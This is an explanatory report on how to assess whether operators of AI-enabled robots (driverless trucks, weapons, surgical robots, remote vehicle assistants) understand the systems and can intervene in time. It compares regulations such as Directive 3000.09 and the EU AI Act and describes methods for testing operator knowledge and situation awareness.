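# Operator awareness and training as a test of adequate human control over AI-enabled robots

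## What the operator is expected to do, and why this has to be assessed

An AI-enabled robotic system is a machine that acts in the physical world and uses learned software for some of its perception or decisions. Engineers train this software on examples, whereas older automation follows rules that someone wrote. Examples include some cars, drones, weapons, surgical robots and factory machines. Most have an operator, a person whose job is to run, supervise or remotely assist the robot while it works, and to intervene if needed.

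Developers often rely on the operator's duty to intervene as part of their safety argument. They may know that the software sometimes misreads its surroundings, but argue that the robot is safe enough because a person will notice and step in. That argument holds only if the person can do so. An operator within reach of a stop button may still act too late or see no reason to act. An assessor therefore needs evidence about the operator as well as about the brakes. The goal, whatever the applicable law calls it, is adequate human control, which means control good enough for the risk at hand that people can keep the robot's behaviour within what they intend and stop it in time.

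### Three operator roles

In direct control with AI assistance, a human moves the machine and the software helps. Surgery is the usual example. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes surgical robots that copy the surgeon's movements and that the surgeon can override at any moment. With modest assistance, software constrains or corrects those movements. At higher levels of autonomy, the robot carries out a task the surgeon has chosen, or a whole procedure, while the surgeon watches. A software upgrade can therefore change the surgeon's job from operating to supervising.

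The operator's job is continuous supervision. The robot does the work while the operator watches throughout and must be ready to step in. Drivers supervise self-steering cars in this way, and crews supervise weapons with automated targeting. Military writers describe such an operator as "on the loop". Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, think this phrase oversimplifies a complicated set of relationships.

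Remote assistance on request is a different kind of task. The British standards body BSI (2023) describes it as information or advice that a remote person gives when an event calls for it, and excludes both driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Nobody has to watch the vehicle between requests. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars.

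The boundary is less firm in practice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven American companies, found that remote assistants generally do not steer or brake, although Tesla's can at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies declined to disclose how often their assistants intervene and gave assurances that the driving software would ignore dangerous advice.

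An incident in Austin, Texas, counts against that assurance. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, the car's system then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to remote work.

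The car was standing still, so no collision was imminent, and the assistant's answer took effect at once. The problem seems to be what the assistant saw or understood, though the preliminary account gives no cause. Senator Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or was looking at outdated images. The office also criticises Waymo's use of overseas staff, but that does not explain this case because the assistant was in Michigan.

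### A truck in a freight yard

A hypothetical case shows what supervision can require of an operator. A driverless truck carries containers between a rail siding and the warehouse doors of a fenced freight yard. Machine-learning software uses data from the truck's cameras and laser sensors to label what is ahead and set the speed. The operator sits in an office some distance away with the truck's camera pictures, a map of the yard and a stop button. The pictures and stop commands travel over a radio link, which adds a delay. On most shifts the operator has nothing to do, because the truck slows for forklifts, waits for people on foot and finishes its rounds.

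One afternoon, a low, empty flatbed trailer is standing partly across the lane, and a worker is kneeling behind it. The software labels the trailer as part of the road surface, so the truck keeps its speed and sounds no alarm. This is a silent failure, one that the robot neither detects nor announces. The operator has to see the trailer, realise that the truck is not slowing for it, and press the button early enough for the command to reach the truck and the brakes to stop it.

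The yard operator works remotely but is not a remote assistant, because the truck never sends requests for help. BSI classifies safety-critical intervention from beyond line of sight as remote driving. The distinction matters for the assessment because a training course built around responding to requests would not prepare the operator to intervene without one.

### The criterion and its neighbours

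An assessment of the operator comes down to three questions:

1. Does the operator understand the system's capabilities and limits?
2. Can the operator intervene in time?
3. Has the operator shown this under realistic conditions?

Understanding the robot means having an accurate mental model, or picture, of how it works, what it will do next and where it fails. This model should match the robot's operating limits, which are the conditions and tasks for which it has been shown to work. The yard operator may have watched the truck stop for hundreds of forklifts and understandably concluded that it stops for everything. Over-estimating the truck in this way leads the operator to intervene late or not at all. An operator who halts the truck at every puddle is under-estimating it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or inaction despite contrary evidence, can keep even an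 operator with an accurate mental model from acting on it when intervention is needed.

Timing depends as much on the yard as on the operator, because even a well-informed operator will fail if the trailer comes into view too late. Operators have to demonstrate the abilities already listed because people can pass a written test on the truck's weaknesses and then miss the trailer on the screen. Attendance records don't measure either their knowledge of those weaknesses or their ability to spot the trailer.

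Several conditions of control lie outside these questions. The operator needs the authority to stop the truck without first calling the shift manager. The interface has to show the trailer clearly enough and keep the stop button within reach. The workload has to be manageable, which it may not be if one person watches six trucks. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describe six dimensions of human control that help separate these conditions from those that depend on the operator. Freedom to choose among possible actions and the ability to change the system's behaviour depend mostly on rules and equipment. Understanding the situation, understanding the system and predicting its behaviour depend on the operator, while having time to decide depends on the operator as well as the rules and equipment.

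Distinguishing these problems is useful because their remedies differ. An organisation that doesn't distinguish them may retrain operators when the fault is in the screen.

When the conditions are missing, control is only "nominal", a term from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish explain that under nominal control, an organisation includes a human mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb blame, and that person has too little time, understanding or influence to affect the result. Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian safety researcher, likewise says in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that control is "not just a symbolic emergency button" and requires real authority, awareness, time and ability.

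The operator criterion is necessary wherever the safety argument relies on a person stepping in, but not otherwise. If a different kind of sensor would reliably stop the truck before it touched anything, a poorly trained supervisor would not make the worker behind the trailer any less safe.

Operator awareness and training are never sufficient by themselves for adequate human control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) draw on two earlier reviews to list what definitions of human control have in common. The list includes training and experience, clear information from the system, a means of intervening and enough time to use it. It also includes a predictable, well-tested machine and an accountability framework that runs from design to decommissioning, neither of which operator skill can provide.

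### Why better automation makes the operator's task harder

A robot that rarely fails may need a more thoroughly trained supervisor than one that fails often. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about automation in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about process plants such as chemical works, with examples from aircraft flight decks.

A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates every task that can be automated and leaves the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given them little thought. The two main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

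Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while novices overshoot and swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may perform like a novice. Operators who are out of practice also cannot easily tell whether an odd response from the plant comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier. They have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

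Knowledge also fades without use. People quickly recall what they use often, but they understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they practice it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first generation of supervisors, who had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. A freight yard that staffs its control room with former truck drivers could look safe for years for the same reason.

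The operator also needs to know what is happening now. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act suddenly has no such preparation and decides on minimal information. Later writers discuss this as situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening now, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Hepworth and colleagues credit the theory to Endsley's work of 1995. A mental model lasts longer than situation awareness. The yard operator, who may have known for months that the truck misreads low objects, will still know it after a coffee break but will have to check again whether a low trailer is standing in the lane.

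Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to support the claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if the organisation installed it because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called monitoring of this kind "an impossible task".

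A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal, and the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that draws on earlier studies and plant experience and reports no new experiment. The half-hour figure applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, and a busy yard might hold attention for longer. Bainbridge also allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice through their normal work. The argument therefore applies most strongly to reliable robots with long quiet stretches.

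Learned software probably makes this problem worse. The computers of 1983 followed specified rules, which an operator could in principle study. There are no such rules for what the yard truck's software will label as road surface, so the operator has to learn its weaknesses from records of where it has failed and from seeing it fail.

### Meaningful human control and the command alternative

An operator should help to secure what is best known as "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year the idea was a central theme of the United Nations talks, although states have never agreed on a definition.

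Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a philosophical basis with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. Their example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. The yard truck could have a similar defect. If nearly every obstacle in its training data was tall, it may have learned to stop only for tall objects. It would then seem to recognise obstacles but fail to stop for a low one, such as a flatbed.

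Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. People can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver cannot make a responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but could when they started drinking. Operators likewise have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unreasonably hard.

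The tracing condition and the operator criterion overlap, but they are not the same. An informed designer can satisfy the tracing condition even if the person at the stop button knows very little, which is not enough for a safety argument that relies on the stop button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise that someone in a position to intervene may still lack control because they lack insight into "the real capabilities of the system". They also doubt that a procedural requirement is enough to make military commanders able to weigh, before every use, a weapon's accuracy, its resistance to tampering and the training of its monitors.

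Hepworth and colleagues would replace the word "control" with "meaningful human command" for military robots. They argue that control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who micromanages it, depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and sacrifices the speed that made the machine attractive. A commander would instead set the purpose, the limits and when the machine must report back, then leave the execution to the machine, as officers do with subordinates. The United Nations expert group has also changed its wording, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

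In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has ordered it to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent, the message fails to get through, and the vehicle proceeds anyway. Approval arrives when it is already partway round. The story ends well only because it was written that way. The commander's limit no longer constrained the vehicle once communication failed, and nobody could have stopped it if the detour had been a mistake.

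The proposal still requires people to understand the machine, and Hepworth and colleagues say that commanders would need realistic training with it to learn its limitations. Commanders would use that understanding to choose limits before departure rather than to intervene during the journey. For a vehicle out of radio contact, that may be the only kind of control available. In the freight yard, limits set in the morning would protect the kneeling worker only if they happened to keep the truck out of that lane. Otherwise, someone would have to stop the truck in the moments before it reached the trailer.

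## What laws and official rules require

A rule on operators can require an organisation to run a training course, make sure operators understand the machine, or show that operators can control it. Official texts usually require training, less often require understanding, and rarely require anyone to watch an operator perform. They also differ on who vouches for the operator, but it is often the organisation that wants to use the machine.

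### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Some of the most detailed requirements apply to American weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators of both kinds must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

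The directive's glossary does not define that phrase. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes the lack of a clear definition. This is a problem for anyone assessing operators, because the directive makes such judgement the purpose of their training but does not specify how much of it a trainee must show.

Paragraph 2.9.b(7) requires the secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, in doctrine, and in tactics, techniques and procedures. The training must prepare operators to exercise appropriate judgement and to follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive sets no minimum hours, pass mark or retraining interval. The organisation that certifies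 the training also develops the weapon and wants to field it.

Under paragraph 2.9.b(8), the same organisations must establish training, and review it periodically, to ensure that operators and commanders know how the weapon's autonomy works, and what its capabilities and limitations are, "under realistic operational conditions". These conditions include what an adversary might do. The paragraph adds limitations, which paragraph (7) does not mention, and commanders, who may decide where to use a weapon without operating it themselves.

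The wording about realistic conditions most naturally describes how the weapon behaves in the field, not the conditions under which operators are tested. A service could probably comply by giving operators a good classroom course on how jamming and decoys affect the weapon. The duty to "ensure" understanding implies some kind of check, but the paragraph does not specify one.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before being put into operational use. At the first review, the officials consider the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review, but not operator training. At the second, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify several things about the operator.

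Under paragraph 4.1.d(1), they verify that the system's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement and to use the weapon with care. This is the closest the directive comes to a performance requirement, but it applies to the package as a whole, not to each person. A service could demonstrate the package with one well-prepared crew and then deploy other crews who had taken the same course.

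Paragraph 4.1.d(4) requires the reviewers to verify that adequate training is available, periodically reviewed, and used by operators and commanders to understand the autonomy's functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic operational conditions. Unused training materials would not meet this requirement. The next paragraph requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", so poor training also weakens the evidence that an interface meets that standard.

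The directive separately requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain more input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area the commander intended. This safeguard helps only when the weapon detects the problem. If it does not, it would continue without requesting operator input, and the operator would have to notice the failure unaided.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

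Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only equipment
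- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

The second group poses the most difficulty for the operator criterion. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon fails. During a massed attack, the operator may have very little time to do so. There is an obvious case for the exemption, since the targets include incoming missiles and people could die if the defence is slow. But the exemption relies on the operator when supervision is hardest, and it means that senior officials do not verify the training as they otherwise would.

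The service must still train the operators of an exempt weapon and certify that it has done so, because paragraphs 2.9.b(7) and (8) cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The exemption removes only the senior officials' check on that certification.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of four senior officials. The waiver covers the review requirements, including the checks on training, and the directive sets no deadline for the service to complete them afterward.

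An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to take it outside the original approval. That list does not include shorter training or less experienced operators. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so a military version of the yard truck would need neither the certificate nor the review.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite made the policy clearer, with a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Outsiders have had little chance to see how strictly officials apply the policy. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so nobody outside can tell what officials have accepted as a demonstration of adequate training.

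Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive as a whole an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. But the directive's requirements for operators are stricter than those in most civilian law, at least for weapons that go through the review.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

The 2023 wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the one to use.

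It is hard to predict how an update would affect the operator requirements. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, which could mean a lighter review. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The definition does not specify who must do the monitoring or how well.

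A separate part of the memorandum orders a national security curriculum on AI within 120 days. It is to train relevant personnel to use AI systems according to guidance and keep them informed about the capabilities and limitations of current AI. This general AI literacy is useful background, but it would not teach a crew the situations in which its own weapon fails.

The definitions also determine which weapons go to senior officials for review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the existing definitions. A small change in the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous could move many weapons into or out of the review, even if the training requirements stayed the same.

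In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the policy's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft is also meant to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, include a fail-safe means of taking manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. These are mostly requirements for equipment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the text still does not detail what the human judgement would look like, and that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

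Two other parts of the draft could do more for operators. One would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which operators could use to discover the weaknesses of learned software. The other would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as anticipated in realistic environments, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

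### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its main duties concern civilian systems that it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. For a surgical robot, the provider would usually be the manufacturer and the deployer the hospital.

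Article 14 is addressed to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which a high-risk system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
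- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows and notices, and points (d) and (e) concern what the overseer can do. The list describes the operator's task better than most. Point (a) would cover the yard operator's need to know about low objects, and it also calls for the overseer to look for malfunctions that the system has not reported.

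However, the provider only has to enable oversight. It can give a surgeon everything needed to understand a robot, and the surgeon may still not understand it. Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, and people who can describe the bias may still fall into it. Point (e) requires a way to stop the system but does not specify how quickly the overseer must be able to use it.

For robots, the training duty comes from Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Competence is a stronger requirement than training, and the authority requirement addresses operators who would otherwise have to call the shift manager before acting. Article 14 refers to training only in a special rule for remote biometric identification, under which two people who meet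 the same three requirements must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

Article 26(2) does not specify a syllabus, examination or certifying body, so the deployer decides who is competent, though an authority may question that decision later. The provider must prove more in advance. Its technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, and for many products an independent body examines that documentation. The rules therefore produce more formal evidence about whether the robot can be overseen than about whether the person on shift is competent to oversee it.

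These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

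The later date is usually the relevant one for robots, but many robots will never come under Article 14 directly. The Act already left cars and civil drones largely to their own safety laws. The political agreement behind the 2026 amendment treated machinery similarly, by removing products under machinery law from the Act's direct application and empowering the Commission to add AI requirements to machinery law instead. Surgical robots, which come under medical device law, did not receive that exemption.

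### The Machinery Regulation

The main law for a factory robot's manufacturer is therefore the Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It regulates the design of machines and deals with operators largely through what the manufacturer must build for them and tell them.

The regulation requires manufacturers first to design hazards out or guard against them, then to inform users of the remaining risks and indicate whether operators need particular training. Where necessary, the instructions must cover that training, but manufacturers do not have to check that anyone took it. EU workplace law separately requires employers to train workers adequately on the equipment they use, including its risks.

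Where relevant, the design rules require a machine with self-evolving behaviour that works at varying levels of autonomy to communicate its planned actions, and the reasons for them, in a way operators can understand. An operator who could see that the yard truck was going to continue straight ahead at full speed would be more likely to notice that it had not recognised the trailer.

The regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which would probably include the truck if it never left the fenced yard. Such a machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it remotely, start it, or move it to a safe position. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, and alert them to dangerous situations that call for intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

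The alert requirement is useful for faults the machine can detect, but much less so for the flatbed, because the software that should raise the alarm has classified the trailer as road. Without an independent sensor, the supervisor has to spot the trailer in the camera picture, and the regulation sets no test of whether a supervisor can do this.

### Road vehicles in Britain and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead licenses companies. Some automated vehicles will travel with nobody on board who is responsible for taking over, and a licensed organisation, called a "no-user-in-charge operator", will oversee those journeys. The people in its control room, who would ordinarily be called operators, are its staff.

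The Act leaves most licensing conditions to regulations. A licence holder must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job, and will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. That responsibility is broader than remote assistance as BSI defines it, because the company must detect problems rather than wait for a request from the vehicle. The Act sets no syllabus or competence test for control-room staff, so how much can be learned about individual staff from a licence will depend on the regulations. The government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

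When a person in the car is expected to take over driving, regulators have tended to specify how much time that person gets instead of what training they need. The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, for example, normally gives the driver ten seconds to take over.

California has more specific rules for people who test automated vehicles on public roads. Under testing regulations adopted in 2018, the manufacturer must make sure that a test driver knows the limitations of the technology and can safely operate the vehicle in all test conditions. The training must include instruction behind the wheel from an experienced driver on what the system can and cannot do, and defensive driving with hands-on practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

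The 2018 rules come closer to the operator's real task than anything in the AI Act, because they require a trainee to sit in the vehicle and practise a recovery. But they set no common pass mark, and the manufacturer runs the training programme and vouches for its own drivers.

For tests without a driver, the same regulations require the manufacturer to train its remote operators and to certify that each has completed enough training to do the job safely. Each operator must also hold the right class of driving licence. A licence shows that someone can drive a car from inside it, which is a different skill from interpreting a stationary car's camera images to answer a question about a school bus. In 2025 California proposed a broad rewrite of the regulations that treats remote driving and remote assistance separately, which would allow different training for the two jobs.

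### Autonomous ships

Shipping already has a detailed model for proving competence. The international convention on training and certifying seafarers (STCW) lists the tasks officers must be able to perform. For each task, it sets out the required knowledge, the acceptable ways to demonstrate the skill (such as experience at sea or an approved simulator), and the criteria for judging the demonstration. National authorities issue the certificates, so the employer is not the only one vouching for the officer.

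The STCW convention was written for people serving on board. Someone who supervises a ship from an office on land may need much of the same seamanship. They may also need skills that no bridge officer needs and that STCW certification does not test, such as recognising that a video feed has frozen.

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships to fill such gaps. Governments working on it agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but must have the means to intervene. Under the agency's timetable, it would adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory code by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. Until then, training for remote crews depends mainly on the country whose flag the ship flies.

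### How the rules compare

The table has separate categories for the existence of training, for understanding, and for demonstrated performance. An entry under performance means the rule requires someone to show that control works in practice.

| Rule | Must training exist? | Must the operator understand the system? | Must anyone demonstrate performance? | Who vouches for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
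| Directive 3000.09, paragraphs 2.9.b(7) and (8) | Yes, with a certificate | Yes, and commanders too | No | The military service or agency |
| Directive 3000.09, paragraphs 4.1.d(1) and (4) | Yes | Yes, through training they actually use | Yes, for the training and equipment as a package | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, for robots | The system must enable understanding | No | The provider, often with an independent body |
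| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Yes | Implied by "competence" | No set test | The deployer |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer states what is needed | The machine must supply the information | Not by the operator | The manufacturer |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | The licensing authority, once the scheme starts |
| California testing rules of 2018, test drivers | Yes, including practical exercises | Yes | No common pass mark | The manufacturer |
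| California testing rules of 2018, remote operators | Yes, with a certificate | Implied by "sufficient" training | No set test beyond a driving licence | The manufacturer |
| STCW, crew on board | Yes | Yes | Yes, by each officer | The national authority |

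## How to test what an operator knows about the robot's abilities and limits

Directive 3000.09 and the EU AI Act both call for people to understand the systems they oversee, but neither specifies how to check that they do. An assessor therefore has to work out what the operator should know and then find a way to test it.

### What the operator needs to know

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes the mental model that someone needs before using such a weapon. This model covers how much the system does by itself, what it might do, how to tell whether it is behaving properly, and how it is likely to change over time. The same list would apply to most robots.

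The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) applies these ideas to a fictional drone operator. She is defending a position against armoured personnel carriers, and her new drone can track a vehicle and finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the radio link. She has used it in the field only twice before. Its software cannot tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar vehicles and the drone has limited processing power. She therefore keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops.

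When the carriers come into view, they are moving fast and raising dust, which could confuse the tracking. The operator still switches on the autonomous mode, because another operator has just lost the link in the final seconds of a manual attack. She confirms the target and flies towards it. The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, farther away than she has ever lost it before. She has to rely on her teammate, who is watching pictures from a second aircraft, to learn that the drone has disabled the carrier.

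Her success is weak evidence that she understood the drone. She did not know whether it could cover that distance alone, and an operator who knew nothing about its limits could have pressed the same buttons with the same result. An examiner could find out more by asking her these questions before the mission:

1. Which mode is the drone in, and what on the display shows this?
2. If the link fails now, will the drone continue, hover or break off? Does the answer change once you have confirmed a target?
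3. If the drone loses sight of the target in the dust, will it look for the same vehicle or choose another?
4. Could it attack one of our own vehicles?
5. At what speeds and distances, and in how much dust, has anyone tested the tracking?
6. What is the last moment at which you can call off the attack?
7. If the video cuts out, can you tell whether the cause is jamming, distance or a fault?
8. Who has to act next after the link fails, and what can they still do?
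9. What did the latest software update change?

The examiner needs the correct answers, most of which only the manufacturer can supply. The European Defence Agency raises the third question but does not answer it. If the manufacturer cannot answer it either, the evidence about the drone is incomplete, and retraining the operator will not fix that.

The fourth question would reveal a plausible misunderstanding. The agency lists as a possible benefit of such drones that they could be instructed to attack only infrastructure and to hold back when they detect people. An operator who had heard about this feature might wrongly assume that it protected her own side's vehicles.

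Some of these answers stay the same for months, while others, such as the current mode, can change in seconds, so no single test covers both well.

### Written tests

A written test measures whether operators can recall or recognise facts about the robot. It is cheap, examiners can mark it consistently, and it can cover rare events that would be dangerous to stage. But it does not show whether operators will think of the right fact when they need it during a shift.

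The total mark can also mislead. A drone operator could answer nine questions out of ten correctly and still wrongly believe that the drone recognises friendly vehicles. An examiner can address this by deciding in advance which questions an operator must answer correctly to pass. Guessing also inflates marks, since a person who knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right.

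It helps to offer "I don't know" as an answer and to give no marks for lucky guesses. The examiner should record "I don't know" separately from confident wrong answers, because an operator who knows they don't know something may ask a colleague or keep the autonomous mode off, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to do either.

### Prediction tests

In a prediction test, the examiner shows the operator a scene, asks what the robot will do, and compares the answer with what the robot does. This task is closer to the supervisor's job, which includes predicting when the robot will not stop.

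In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) ran a test like this with 41 people at their university. The participants were building a model aeroplane and needed items from a table in front of a humanoid robot. If they thought the robot could see an item, they asked the robot for it; otherwise they said they would fetch it themselves. People can see across more than 180 degrees, but this robot's camera covered only about 54. Without help, 66 percent of participants judged correctly. About half the participants also tried a headset that displayed blocks on the table at the edges of the robot's view. With the headset, 95 percent of them judged correctly.

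The 66 percent is only slightly above the 60 percent or so that people would have scored by always assuming the robot could see the item, since it could see two or three of the four items. In any prediction test where the robot succeeds in most scenes, a trainee can score well by always predicting success, yet miss every failure. Examiners should include plenty of failures and report separately how many of them the trainee predicted.

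Participants' confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. They rated their confidence at an average of 5.7 out of 7 without help and 5.9 with the blocks on the table, a difference too small to be evidence of a change.

A prediction test also covers only the scenes the examiner chose. If trainees saw those scenes during training, the test may measure their memory of the course. New scenes are better, preferably ones that differ from familiar scenes in one relevant feature, such as the height of an obstacle.

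### Explanations in the operator's own words

People can make the right prediction for the wrong reason. A yard operator may correctly say that the truck will stop for a forklift, but only because they believe it stops for anything in its way. An examiner who asks for the reason will discover the mistake before the operator relies on the truck to stop for a flatbed trailer, which it may not do.

Wang and colleagues found a misunderstanding this way. One of their displays used triangular panels, running from the robot's eyes to the table, to block off the areas that the robot could not see. Four people judged wrongly with this display. Their written comments showed that they had mistaken the panels for beams of vision and thought the robot could see only what was inside them. From the scores alone, the researchers would have known about the four errors but not about the fault in the display,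 which a designer could fix.

Explanations are harder to mark than predictions. Articulate trainees may get credit for repeating the manual, and experienced operators may notice things they struggle to put into words. People can also invent a reason after making a guess. An examiner can reduce these problems by listing beforehand what a good answer must contain and by changing the scene to see whether the trainee's next prediction follows from the explanation.

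### Freeze-probe tests

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. It measures the operator's awareness of the current situation rather than lasting knowledge of the robot. The operator works in a simulator until the examiner freezes it and blanks the screens. The examiner then asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and checks the answers against the simulator's record.

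In the freight yard, the examiner could freeze the simulation just after the trailer comes into view, then ask what is in the lane, whether the truck has started to slow for it, and where the truck will be in five seconds. An operator who saw the trailer but assumed that the truck had detected it too might get the first question right and the other two wrong.

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive such questions. The researchers listed the operator's goals, the decisions each goal required, and the information needed for each decision. Thirty-one participants then guided 20 simulated robots towards a target, using a tablet to mark hazards that the robots could not detect. Each task lasted five minutes and included two pauses with 14 questions each. Participants also rated their own awareness after each task.

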